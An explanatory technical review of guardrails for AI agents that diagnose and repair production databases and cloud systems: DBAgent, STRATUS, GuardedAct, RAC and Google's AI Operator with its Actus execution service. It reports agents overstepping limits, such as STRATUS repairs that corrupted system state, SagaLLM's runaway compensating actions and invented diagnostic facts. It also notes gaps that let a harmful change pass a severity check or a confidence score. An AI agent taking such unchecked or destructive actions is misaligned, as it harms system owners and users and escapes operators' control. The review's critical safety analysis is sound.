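Chen and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They built the tasks from records of real incidents, each with measurements, logs, plans and the experts' diagnosis. For each incident, the model made several attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score was

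score = 0.2 × format + 0.1 × planning + 0.5 × answer + 0.2 × progress

with each part between 0 and 1. Format measures whether the agent's steps are well formed, and planning measures whether it calls the tools it planned to call. The answer earns 1 if both the cause and the remedy are right, and 0 otherwise.

The progress reward is for steps that narrow down the cause. A separate statistical model, trained on old incidents, assigns a probability P(c) to each possible cause c, and the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), measures the uncertainty. The reward is the fall in entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of causes. If there are four equally likely causes and a measurement rules out two, the entropy falls from log 4 to log 2, and the reward is log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may favour common diagnoses over rare or new ones, which is one reason they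 gave it a small weight.

*DBAgent* argues for reinforcement learning on the grounds that an agent should learn from the effects of its own actions. For example, giving each query more memory reduces disk use, but may exhaust the machine's memory when many queries run at once. The agent can learn little of this in training, because the environment is a frozen snapshot that returns an error if the agent tries to change the memory setting. Only rewritten queries run, and they pass if they return the same result and take no longer than before. For other remedies, the software checks whether the agent's proposal matches the one in the incident record, so it rejects different repairs that would also have worked and accepts matching ones without testing their effect on the database in its state at the time.

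### Test results

The benchmark has 1,082 cases, half for training and half for testing. DBAgent solved 88 per cent of the easy test cases and 68 per cent of the hard ones. The best competing agent, which searches through a tree of prepared diagnostic steps, solved 65 and 50 per cent, although its language model has 235 billion parameters and DBAgent's has 8 billion. On 143 cases from scenarios excluded from training, DBAgent solved 78 per cent and the best competitor 64 per cent. Most of those scenarios were easy, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar hard faults.

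Reinforcement learning made a large difference. Without it, a version trained only to imitate 1,800 expert diagnoses solved 18 per cent of the hard cases. The knowledge base mattered about as much. Replacing the edited version with the raw manuals and incident records cut overall success from 84.5 to 29.2 per cent. About 5 per cent of DBAgent's diagnoses contained invented facts or tools, as judged by another language model.

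These results are strong for diagnosis, but an agent that is wrong in 32 per cent of hard cases shouldn't apply its own remedies without further safeguards, and Huawei didn't allow it to.

### What DBAgent executes and what it recommends

Chen and colleagues connect DBAgent to Autopilot, Huawei's service for monitoring, alerts and automatic remediation. In the deployment they describe, Autopilot's alerts or scheduled health checks start the agent, which investigates and returns a report. This role is narrower than the one in their abstract, which says that DBAgent diagnoses and remediates incidents in production clusters.

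| Step | Who carries it out in production |
|---|---|
| Read measurements, logs, query plans and settings | DBAgent, with read-only access to listed tools and a limit on how often it may call them |
| Search the knowledge base, infer the cause, write the report | DBAgent |
| Check the report's claims against the evidence | A separate language model |
| Change a setting, an index, a table or a resource limit, or end a user's session | DBAgent only recommends it; rule-based software labels the risk, and a person must approve it in Huawei's existing workflow |
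| Handle a case with weak or conflicting evidence | Human database administrators |

The read-only access is the most important guardrail here. A wrong diagnosis can waste an engineer's time or lead them to approve a bad repair, but the agent can't make the change itself. The limit on calls is also useful, because diagnosis can add load to a database that may already be overloaded. For example, EXPLAIN ANALYZE, one of the commands behind DBAgent's tools, times a query by running it.

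Chen and colleagues describe no automatic comparison or rollback after a person approves one of DBAgent's recommendations. If the recommendation is a new index, the engineer is in the same position as the Azure customer who ran the command by hand. By contrast, Azure's service measures an index after creating it, and STRATUS, a research system, tests whether a repair has made a fault more severe.

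Huawei used DBAgent in its internal business software from February to June 2025, and the number of support requests that people had to handle fell by 60 per cent. From July to September, a large Chinese bank used it on more than 15 database clusters, and the average time to handle a problem fell by 87 per cent. The paper describes no comparison group that worked without the agent over the same months, so some of the change may have other causes. It also doesn't report how many of the diagnoses in production were correct.

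Outdated knowledge accounted for 19 per cent of the failures, rare faults for 17 per cent, and invented content for 9 per cent. Citing evidence for each recommendation, as DBAgent does, doesn't protect against outdated knowledge, because the outdated page is the evidence. The engineer who approves the change has to know that the page is out of date.

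## STRATUS and GuardedAct: undoing a repair, and simulating it first

Huawei's DBAgent leaves every repair to a person. STRATUS, a research system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, repairs faults without waiting for approval and undoes a repair that makes things worse. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the risk of "making things worse" as a main barrier to letting agents act on important live systems. GuardedAct, a more recent research system, tries each repair on a simulated copy of the system before applying it to the real one. This avoids testing repairs on real users, as STRATUS must, but the simulation may be wrong.

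### Four agents, two of which can write

STRATUS works on Kubernetes, a widely used platform that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes runs them in pods, small units that it can start, stop and replace separately. Like AWS's control planes, it works from a record of what should exist, such as three copies of the checkout program.

The detection agent watches logs and measurements for signs of a fault, and the diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both have read-only access. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails, so these two need write access. Ordinary software, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

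*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more strictly than STRATUS, whose mitigation agent both plans a repair and executes it. In AOI, an Observer plans the work but can't run any commands. A Probe runs read-only commands for it, and an Executor makes changes using only commands from an approved list. This prevents the planning model from accessing the live system directly, but the Executor may still run an approved command based on a wrong diagnosis.

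### The rule for keeping a repair

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity µ of a system's state s as

µ(s) = w1 × alerts + w2 × service-level violations + w3 × lost capacity

A service-level violation is a broken promise about the service, such as a response time above the promised maximum, and lost capacity is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive. If they are 1, 2 and 3, for example, a system with four alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. If the whole system is unavailable, its severity is infinite.

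The safety property is called Transactional No-Regression. It treats each repair as a transaction, to be kept or abandoned as a whole. The mitigation agent records the state, runs its commands and measures the severity again. It commits the repair if the system hasn't crashed and

µ(after) ≤ µ(before)

Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that a repair contains at most K commands. They set K to 20 after testing limits from 3 to 30 steps. The success rate on the benchmark rose from zero with 3 steps to about 54 per cent with 10, and levelled off after 15. The limit is therefore based on how many steps the agents need to succeed rather than on how much disruption a live system can tolerate.

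The proof shows by induction that whenever no repair is in progress, severity is at most b, its value when the detection agent finds the fault. Induction means showing that a claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

1. At the start, severity equals b, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds at some later point. If an agent then only reads, the state stays the same and so does the severity.
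3. If the mitigation agent completes a repair and commits it, the new severity is at most the severity before the repair, which was at most b.
4. If the undo agent reverses the repair, the system returns to its earlier state, whose severity was at most b.

Every possible step preserves the claim, so it holds however many repairs the agents attempt.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. It stops Kubernetes from placing new pods there, removes the existing ones and starts copies elsewhere. Severity begins at 12, rises to 18 while the pods are moving, and ends at 9. The agent commits the repair because the final severity is lower than the initial severity.

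In another example, severity starts at 15. The agent stops every copy of a program, switches to a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Because this is higher than at the start, the undo agent restores the old version, and severity returns to 15. The original fault is still there, and the agent can try something else.

### The undo stack

STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which it takes the newest entry first. Each entry holds a change and the state of the affected object before that change. Suppose an agent raises the online shop's connection limit from 50 to 80 and then to 100. Undo sets the limit back to 80 and then to 50. If it reversed the older change first, the limit would end at 80 instead of 50.

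The stack covers only the objects the agent changed, so undoing a repair doesn't overwrite the rest of the system. Returning these objects to their old state is relatively easy in Kubernetes, because the software sends it the recorded description and Kubernetes works out the changes needed to match it.

STRATUS refuses actions that cannot be undone or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, and it refuses to delete a namespace, a named group of objects that may contain an entire application. It also rejects several commands joined into one, because nobody can check every possible combination. It rejects commands that open an interactive session too, because an agent would wait in it indefinitely. With GPT-4o, 10.5 per cent of the commands would have hung without this filter. Where Kubernetes supports it, STRATUS also does a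 dry run before making a change.

These guardrails have gaps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

One recorded repair shows how a failed attempt can obstruct the next one. In a test hotel-booking application, the databases couldn't start because their storage classes, the definitions Kubernetes uses to create disks, were missing. The mitigation agent created one of them but specified a type of storage that the test system didn't have. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the storage type of an existing class, so it would have rejected a corrected version with the same name. The undo agent deleted the faulty class. On the next attempt, the mitigation agent created all six missing classes with the right type.

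The software was stricter here than the formal rule, because it undid the first attempt when the application still failed its health checks. If severity hadn't changed, the formal rule would have committed the faulty class and left it to obstruct later attempts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the moments between repairs. The severity during a repair, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", is hidden only from the other agents. Users experience the rise from 12 to 18, and in the example with the faulty version, every copy of the program stops for a time. The limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long this can last, because a single restart might take several minutes. If a repair also brings down the control plane, the undo agent may be unable to send the commands to reverse it.

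A repair also commits if severity stays the same. For example, a repair might clear a warning about disk space but trigger an alert about failed payments. The formula counts alerts regardless of how serious they are, so the total is unchanged and the agent keeps the repair.

Damage that µ doesn't measure can look like an improvement. When the shop's disk is nearly full, an agent could clear the alert by deleting a table of old invoices. Severity would fall, so the agent would commit the change and nothing would trigger an undo. The command filter would have to block the deletion. The commit rule can also miss delayed harm. For example, moving the shop's database to four cores at 02:00 would leave severity unchanged until lunchtime.

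The proof assumes exact undo, which the software only approximates. Kubernetes can restore an old setting or start a new copy of a deleted pod, but it can't recover data that existed only in the old pod's memory or recall a payment request sent to a bank. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and effects on outside systems may need compensating actions. An exact undo could also erase orders that customers placed during the repair.

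The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. But a memory leak can get worse while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, and an engineer or an autoscaling rule may make a change without using the agents' lock. Severity could then rise above b even if every agent followed the rules. Conversely, the agent may keep a harmful repair because traffic happened to fall and some alerts cleared.

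There is some evidence that the safeguards fail in practice. Yang and colleagues ran STRATUS for comparison with AOI and report that STRATUS attempted some repairs too early, corrupted the system's state and caused further failures. They don't say how often this happened, and they were presenting AOI as a competing system.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that introduce faults into running test applications and check whether an agent repairs them. They also tested versions that could make only one attempt, or could try again but not undo the previous attempt first. These are the results with GPT-4o:

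| | AIOpsLab, 13 faults | ITBench, 18 faults |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, several attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired nine faults with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left behind, and Chen and colleagues found that failed repairs made the system progressively harder to repair.

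On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed pods, because the benchmark's software didn't reapply the fault to the new ones. Chen and colleagues warn that this might not work on real faults that survive a restart, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Many of the agent's other changes were obvious mistakes, such as a made-up version name for a program, and it could correct them on the next attempt without undoing anything.

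Thirteen faults is a small sample, and the result depended on the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies. Success was 69.2 per cent at a temperature of zero and ranged from 33 to 56 per cent at four higher temperatures.

Repeated attempts also took time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per AIOpsLab fault, compared with less than four minutes and $0.21 for the benchmark's own agent. It retried at least once on more than 80 per cent of the problems and at least five times on more than 30 per cent. Retries in a test application use only time and money, but in production each attempt could expose customers to another period of higher severity.

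The models in these tests date from 2024. With STRATUS, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the openly available Llama 3.3 each repaired 23.1 per cent of the AIOpsLab faults. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 76.9 per cent using AIOpsLab's own agent, which has no undo. A more capable model may therefore need undo less often to succeed, but when it fails to repair a fault, it may still leave the system worse than before.

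Chen and colleagues used success, time, steps and cost for comparison, but none of these measures shows whether an undo restored the earlier state exactly. A direct test of that safety property would compare the whole system, including its data, before a failed repair and after its undo.

### Undo with several agents and systems

STRATUS uses a lock that lets only one of its agents write at a time, so that they don't interfere with each other. This becomes slow when a company has many agents, and the lock doesn't apply to other teams' agents.

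Suppose the shop has two groups of servers, A and B, and either can handle checkout alone. One agent sees that B is healthy and takes A out of service for a repair. At the same moment, another agent sees that A is healthy and takes B out of service. Both precondition checks were correct when they ran, and the agents changed different servers, but checkout is now down. Database engineers call this kind of conflict write skew.

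In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose that the software coordinating the agents record each task's footprint, meaning everything the task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The agent that took out A had read the state of B, which the other agent then changed. The coordinating software could detect this conflict and make one agent wait. But nobody knows the full footprint in advance, because an agent decides what to read as it works.

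Footprints would also help limit how much an undo reverses. Suppose one agent raises a connection limit, a second reads the new limit and sends more traffic to those servers, and a third enlarges an unrelated disk. Undoing only the first change would leave the servers with more traffic than they can handle. Restoring a snapshot of everything would also reverse the third agent's work. Under the proposal, the software would undo the limit increase and the traffic change that depended on it, but keep the larger disk.

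One task may also change several systems. For example, an agent might edit a configuration file, update a database and call another company's service. Each system may store old versions differently, or not at all. Undoing the change to the file but not the one to the database could leave the two inconsistent. Mraz and colleagues want every request to carry an identifier for its task, so that each system can find and reverse the right changes.

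This requires cooperation from the outside systems. They would need to reverse everything linked to an identifier, and either hold a change as provisional until the agent confirms it or offer a compensating action. They would also need to reject a change if the facts the agent relied on are no longer true, and declare which operations are reversible and how. Finally, they should give each agent a lightweight private copy to work on. A rented machine or a payment service without these features may offer only a compensating action, or none at all.

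Mraz and colleagues haven't built this coordinating software, but they measured the problem on four programming tasks. In one, agents working in parallel finished about 40 per cent sooner than agents working in turn, but they overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had removed. After the planning model was given the failed plan and added the missing dependencies, the parallel agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast. Programming is a favourable case because version-control software keeps earlier versions of every file. Mraz and colleagues point out that in incident response, effects are visible immediately and often irreversible.

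### Compensating actions from a log

Where no earlier version exists to restore, an agent needs compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), presents software that can be added to an existing agent to run them. RAC logs every operation the agent requests, with its inputs and result. If an operation fails and the error looks temporary, RAC retries it. If the operation still hasn't succeeded, RAC prompts a language model for an alternative. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed operation.

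For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, RAC cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in its log. It then reports the cancellations to the agent, so the agent can plan its next step from the actual state of the bookings.

RAC needs to match operations with the actions that compensate for them, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". A developer can declare such pairs when setting up the agent, or the provider of an operation can include them in the operation's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to guess the compensating action. If it still finds none, it treats the operation as having no side effects.

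That last assumption is dangerous for infrastructure, because some operations, such as permanent deletions, have no compensating action. STRATUS refuses an action that it can't undo, whereas RAC lets it run and then skips it during recovery. An operator who used RAC on a live system should block any write operation that has no declared compensating action. The operator also needs a plan for when a compensating action fails, because RAC then stops its rollback and reports the error.

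The tests involved customer service, travel and scheduling. In the hardest case, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the test software made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this correctly in two runs out of three, while an ordinary agent failed all three. With GPT-5.4, a more advanced model, RAC failed all three. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model invented information, but three runs are too few to tell.

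Perera and colleagues also tested SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the recovery. On a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine and no limit on spending, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. They had to rebuild parts of SagaLLM to run it, so the original may behave differently. The result is still a good reason to cap compensating actions too, since each one is another change to a live system.

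### Simulating the repair with GuardedAct

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, treat a repair proposed by a language model like untrusted code and test it before allowing it to run. Their system, GuardedAct, starts with a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. A language model then proposes a ranked list of repairs from a catalogue of five actions:

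- restart a service;
- drain it, which means sending it no new work while it finishes what it has;
- shift its traffic elsewhere;
- limit the number of requests it accepts;
- return its configuration to an earlier version.

The catalogue does not include deletion, which removes the most obvious way to lose data. A restart can still destroy whatever a program held only in memory.

GuardedAct then builds a simplified copy of the system, in which small programs stand in for the real services and replay the last five minutes of measurements. The simulator applies the proposed action to one of these programs and calculates how the effects spread over the next 60 simulated seconds. Unlike an ordinary dry run, it predicts how services will perform.

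The estimate of the blast radius is

B(a) = sum over affected services s of w(s) × p(s | a)

Here w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute during which action a leaves the service degraded. A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points or its slowest responses take more than 50 per cent longer. The calculation includes services up to three steps away in the dependency map.

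Suppose restarting checkout degrades checkout itself (weight 0.8) for 30 of the 60 seconds and the payment service (weight 0.5) for 12 seconds. The blast radius is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

GuardedAct labels the risk low, medium or high by comparing B with the values from 50 past incidents. The decision to run the action, however, depends on a separate score for how safely it can be reversed:

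confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r)

Cai and colleagues used 30 past recoveries to set r, a fixed estimate of how reversible that type of action is. If the confidence is at least 0.6, GuardedAct runs the action automatically; otherwise it asks a person. In the example, if the worst proposal has a blast radius of 1, the restart scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so GuardedAct asks a person. A limit on requests with the same blast radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725, so GuardedAct runs it automatically.

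Rearranging the formula gives the largest blast radius that each type of action may have and still run without approval:

| Action | Reversibility r | Largest B allowed, as a share of the worst proposal's |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | No limit |
| Request limit | 0.45 | 73% |
| Traffic shift | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |

A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.9, so it runs no matter how much damage the simulation predicts. This is a weakness because returning to an earlier configuration isn't always safe.

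A further problem is that a harmful action can run without approval if the model also proposes something much worse, because the score compares each action with the worst proposal. Suppose the model proposes a restart with a blast radius of 4 and a traffic shift with a blast radius of 10. The restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs. On its own, the restart would have scored 0.1 and gone to a person. An operator could fix both problems by also requiring approval for any action with a high risk label, since the label doesn't depend on the other proposals.

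### Test results for GuardedAct

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a 30-pod test application that researchers often use, a small social network. They introduced an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network connection, and ran 100 trials of each. Recovery means that the system became healthy within five minutes. Collateral damage is the percentage of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded.

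| | Recovery | Collateral damage | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s |
| Language model limited to the five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s |

The simulation added 8.2 seconds per action on average, an acceptable delay if it prevents a second outage. But more than half of the reduction in collateral damage came from limiting the model to five actions, which cut it from 25.6 to 14.2 per cent. Part of the rest may come from human review, because GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of its actions to a person. Cai and colleagues don't describe how the reviewers decided.

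They also removed parts of GuardedAct one at a time. Without the simulation, recovery fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for the memory leak and the wrong setting. Without the confidence score, it fell by 14 to 20 points, because risky actions ran and caused new failures. That drop would put recovery without the score at about 67 to 73 per cent, below the 78 per cent of the version with neither the simulation nor the score. The paper doesn't explain why adding a simulation alone would make recovery worse, so these figures are weak evidence for how much each part contributes.

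Operators can adjust the threshold of 0.6. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12 per cent to under 2 per cent, but recovery fell from 94 to 65 per cent and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5 to 80 per cent. A high threshold might suit a payment system with engineers on duty all night, but it would suit a small team much less, because a repair needed at 03:00 could wait hours for approval.

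### When the simulation is wrong

An accurate simulation can still allow the wrong repair. Suppose the diagnosis attributes a fault in the shop's payment service to its recommendation service. The simulator correctly predicts that restarting the recommendation service will barely affect anyone, so GuardedAct restarts it, but payments keep failing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may automatically run an action that looks safe but targets the wrong service, and they haven't tested it with unreliable diagnoses.

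A gap in the dependency map is more dangerous. Suppose the payroll system started using the shop's cache (a store of frequently used data) last week, and nobody updated the map. Because the map lacks this connection, the simulator predicts that draining the cache won't affect payroll. The estimated blast radius is then too small and the confidence score too high, and payroll stops when the agent drains the cache.

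The stand-in programs also lack much of what makes real software fail, because they only replay measurements. They may not reproduce a database that runs out of connections or a program that takes ten minutes to restart because it has to reload its data. The simulation covers one minute, so it misses any harm that begins later. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that replayed measurements can't capture everything that may happen in production. They tested only one application with five kinds of fault.

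GuardedAct therefore still needs to check the real system after a repair. In tests, it rolled back successfully 90 per cent of the time when its health checks failed. An undo stack like the one in STRATUS could help with some of the failed rollbacks, if the action is reversible and the damage shows up in the measurements. The operator should also record the simulator's predictions and compare them with what happened. If payroll fails after the simulator predicted a blast radius of zero, the operator should correct the map and require approval for similar actions until the predictions match the results again.

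## Google's AI Operator and the service that executes its changes

Google runs its agent, AI Operator, on its own production systems, whereas the published tests of STRATUS and GuardedAct used test applications. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. It makes changes without approval in minor incidents, but an engineer must accept its proposal before it carries out critical operations. In both cases, AI Operator has no direct access to the tools that change production. It sends a request to a separate service, the Actuation Agent or Actus, which checks the request and executes it.

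### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the online shop's checkout runs in four cells, groups of servers that operators can take out of service separately. A load balancer divides customer requests among the cells. At 11:00 an alert comes in that a fifth of the requests to cell B are failing.

At Google, a read-only system called AI Alert can add context before anyone responds to an alert. It has about two minutes to search measurements, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and it links each finding to its source. AI Operator then runs several investigations in parallel. For the shop, one might examine recent releases while another examines the services that checkout depends on. The agent also uses the team's written instructions for the alert, descriptions of how to handle particular problems, and examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, when these exist.

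The on-call engineer can read the agent's reasoning as it works and redirect it at any step. AI Operator gives the model as little text as possible at each step, because a model may lose track or invent facts during a long investigation.

Suppose the investigations find errors only in cell B, although all four cells run the same software. The agent concludes that the fault is local and decides to drain the cell by having the load balancer stop sending it requests. Draining is a mitigation, a change that ends the harm to users without necessarily repairing the fault. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) explain in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that Google's engineers often mitigate before they know the cause. AI Operator looks for the cause first, which can avoid a useless mitigation but leaves users waiting longer.

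After Actus has drained the cell, AI Operator waits for a set period and then checks the alert. It stops if the alert has cleared; otherwise it investigates again and plans another mitigation. If it can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its findings so that the engineer doesn't have to start the investigation from scratch.

A cleared alert is rather weak verification. The alert for cell B would clear after a drain even if the diagnosis were wrong, because the cell would no longer be receiving requests. If the real cause were a fault in some customers' records, the errors would move with those customers to the other cells. Even if the diagnosis is right, somebody still has to repair cell B and return it to service.

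### How Actus handles a request

Actus gives the agent a filtered catalogue of the actions available for the case, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent chooses one and submits a request, then Actus fills in the necessary parameters to produce a concrete plan. For example, "Drain cell B" might become an instruction to remove one named entry from the load balancer. Software can check this plan more easily than a general intention, but if the agent has named the wrong cell, the plan will still target that cell.

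Before it executes the plan, Actus does a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident. The incident check would stop an agent from draining a cell during unrelated work or after an engineer has closed the incident, but it doesn't establish that draining is the right response.

Actus also looks for concurrent actions, such as another agent's drain of cell C. The tools have their own limits too. The drain tool checks that enough capacity remains and caps how many drains may run across Google's systems. It applies these rules to engineers as well as agents, because Google wants no tool to be able to take down production by itself.

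Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the Actuation Agent's guardrails as deterministic, so the same inputs give the same decision, although its name may suggest a second language model.

Once the drain has begun, Actus polls the infrastructure, repeatedly requesting its current state until the operation succeeds or fails. This lets it detect a drain that the load balancer accepted but never completed. AI Operator later checks the alert to see whether the completed drain helped.

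Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission for autonomous changes everywhere at once. Pausing a change doesn't undo it, so if Actus has moved half of cell B's traffic when an engineer presses the button, the engineer still has to decide what to do with the other half.

### A drain that becomes dangerous at the peak

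Suppose each of the shop's cells can handle 1,000 requests a second. At 11:00 the region receives 2,400 requests a second, or 600 per cell, and cell B fails 20 per cent of its share, or 120 a second. If Actus drains cell B, the other three cells receive 800 each, which is within their capacity, and the failures stop.

At 20:00, the regional peak, 3,600 requests arrive each second. Each cell receives 900, and cell B fails 180 of its share. Draining cell B would now send all 3,600 requests to the other three cells, which together can handle only 3,000. At least 600 requests a second would go unserved, more than three times the number the original fault affected. The overload might also slow the remaining requests or bring down the healthy cells one after another.

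With N equal cells, draining one is safe only if

total load ≤ (N − 1) × capacity of one cell

For the shop, the limit is 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 requests a second. The command is the same at 11:00 and 20:00, so giving the agent permission to drain one cell allows the command both when it is safe and when it is dangerous.

Google therefore assesses the risk of each action at the time of the request. It considers the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and the remaining error budget, which is the amount of failure a service can have before it misses its reliability target. Malesevic and Heiser add that another system assigns risk categories to past incidents, and agents can consult these before a mitigation.

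AI Operator may request autonomous execution of the drain at 20:00. If Actus finds a raised risk score or an unusual state in production, it downgrades the request, which means it holds the drain and sends it to an engineer for approval. The engineer could add capacity before draining the cell. If no capacity is available, it may be better to leave cell B in service until the peak passes, since 180 failures a second are less harmful than 600.

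Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish a formula for the risk score, whereas Cai and colleagues published one for GuardedAct. They also don't explain whether Actus fails closed when a check is unavailable, or whether an engineer can approve a drain that has failed the capacity check. If failing that check only triggers a request for approval, an engineer in a hurry can still overload the region by approving the drain.

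A drain can also become dangerous after it has passed every check. At 17:00 the shop might receive 2,800 requests a second, which three cells can handle. The alert clears and AI Operator finishes its work. Three hours later the peak arrives with cell B still out of service, and the region is short of capacity by 600 requests a second. To prevent this, the capacity check would have to use the highest load expected while the cell is drained, or somebody would have to return the cell to service before the peak.

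### From L0 to L4

Google describes how much an agent may do by itself with five levels of autonomy:

| Level | Work done by software | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | None of the incident response | Investigate, approve and make every change |
| L1, assisted | Monitor, investigate and suggest a cause | Approve and make every change |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also make the change | Approve each plan first |
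| L3, high autonomy | Also approve limited actions in specified situations | Handle new situations and incidents that need several steps |
| L4, full autonomy | Plan a series of actions, watch their effects and adapt until the system is stable | No required step during the incident |

AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. The boundary between L3 and L4 is blurred, because AI Operator already plans a second mitigation when the first fails, and trying alternatives is one of the abilities that define L4.

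A team reaches L1 mainly by adopting the tools. L2 requires a safe way to execute actions and confidence that the agent can propose correct ones. L3 is much harder to reach because nobody reviews the change first. The agent must show sustained, statistically significant success in the specified situation when Google compares its answers with records that people have verified. For L4, it must also manage incidents that need several steps.

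Google builds these records with software that reconstructs what its engineers did from chat messages, notes and commands. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which action mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google calls the human-verified answers "Gold". It has more automatic labels than Gold ones, some calibrated against Gold and others produced by simple rules.

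Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. Conventional software marks the final answer correct only if it matches the record exactly, including details such as which program to roll back and to which version. A language model grades the investigation that led to the answer.

Poor labels can make an agent's score too low or too high. Suppose an agent chooses the right action in 95 per cent of incidents, but 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the agent matches a correct label in only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of cases. If the labels contain the same mistakes that the agent makes, the score can be too high. Google therefore has people review a varied sample of incidents to estimate the agent's true precision, the share of its proposed actions that are right. Precision is especially important at L3 because a wrong action may cause a second incident,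 whereas an agent that proposes nothing leaves the incident to an engineer.

Even perfect labels would show only whether the agent agrees with what an engineer did. Like the frozen incidents used to train DBAgent, the records don't show what would have happened if the engineer had acted differently. If an agent matched the engineers' drains in a hundred incidents at quiet hours, its score would still be little evidence of how it would act at a regional peak. A tired engineer may also accept a wrong suggestion, which would then become a Gold label.

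### The published results

Google's published figures on faster mitigation are for tools that help engineers. In a randomised comparison, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10 per cent. A second tool, which collects the relevant evidence on one screen, reduced the time by roughly 44 per cent for the incidents it supports. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a randomised comparison for the second figure, so part of the difference might come from the kinds of incidents the tool supports.

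Both are L1 results, since an engineer still decided what to do. They are good evidence that AI can speed up diagnosis, but they don't show that Actus can safely execute a change without approval.

The white paper gives no success or harm rate for autonomous changes. AI Operator ran on the "thousands of incidents", but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many ended in a change, how many changes went ahead without approval, or how often Actus downgraded a request. They illustrate two outcomes. In one, the agent diagnosed and mitigated the problem correctly. In the other, it misdiagnosed the problem and failed to mitigate it, after which a language model criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

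Even a perfect record would be hard to interpret without the number of changes. If each change independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of no harm in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3 ÷ n, the highest harm rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. After 300 harmless changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1 per cent, which might be acceptable for restarting one program but not for draining a region. A record from minor incidents would also be weak evidence about critical ones.

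A bad autonomous change could do Google a lot of harm, so the fact that it allows autonomous changes suggests that its internal results are reasonably good. But people outside the company can evaluate only the design.

### Should a person approve every change?

Google's main argument for autonomy is volume. It expects AI coding tools to make software development up to four times as fast, and it wants the cost of operations to stay steady. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that people who must review several times as much code will tire and start approving it without proper scrutiny. Their warning is about code review, but it also applies to mitigations if more changes bring more incidents.

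If an engineer needs three minutes to review a proposed mitigation, forty requests in a shift would take two hours. The requests also won't arrive evenly. A regional failure might produce twenty at once, and the last would wait nearly an hour. Actus is designed to send more requests to people when production is in an unusual state, which adds to the problem.

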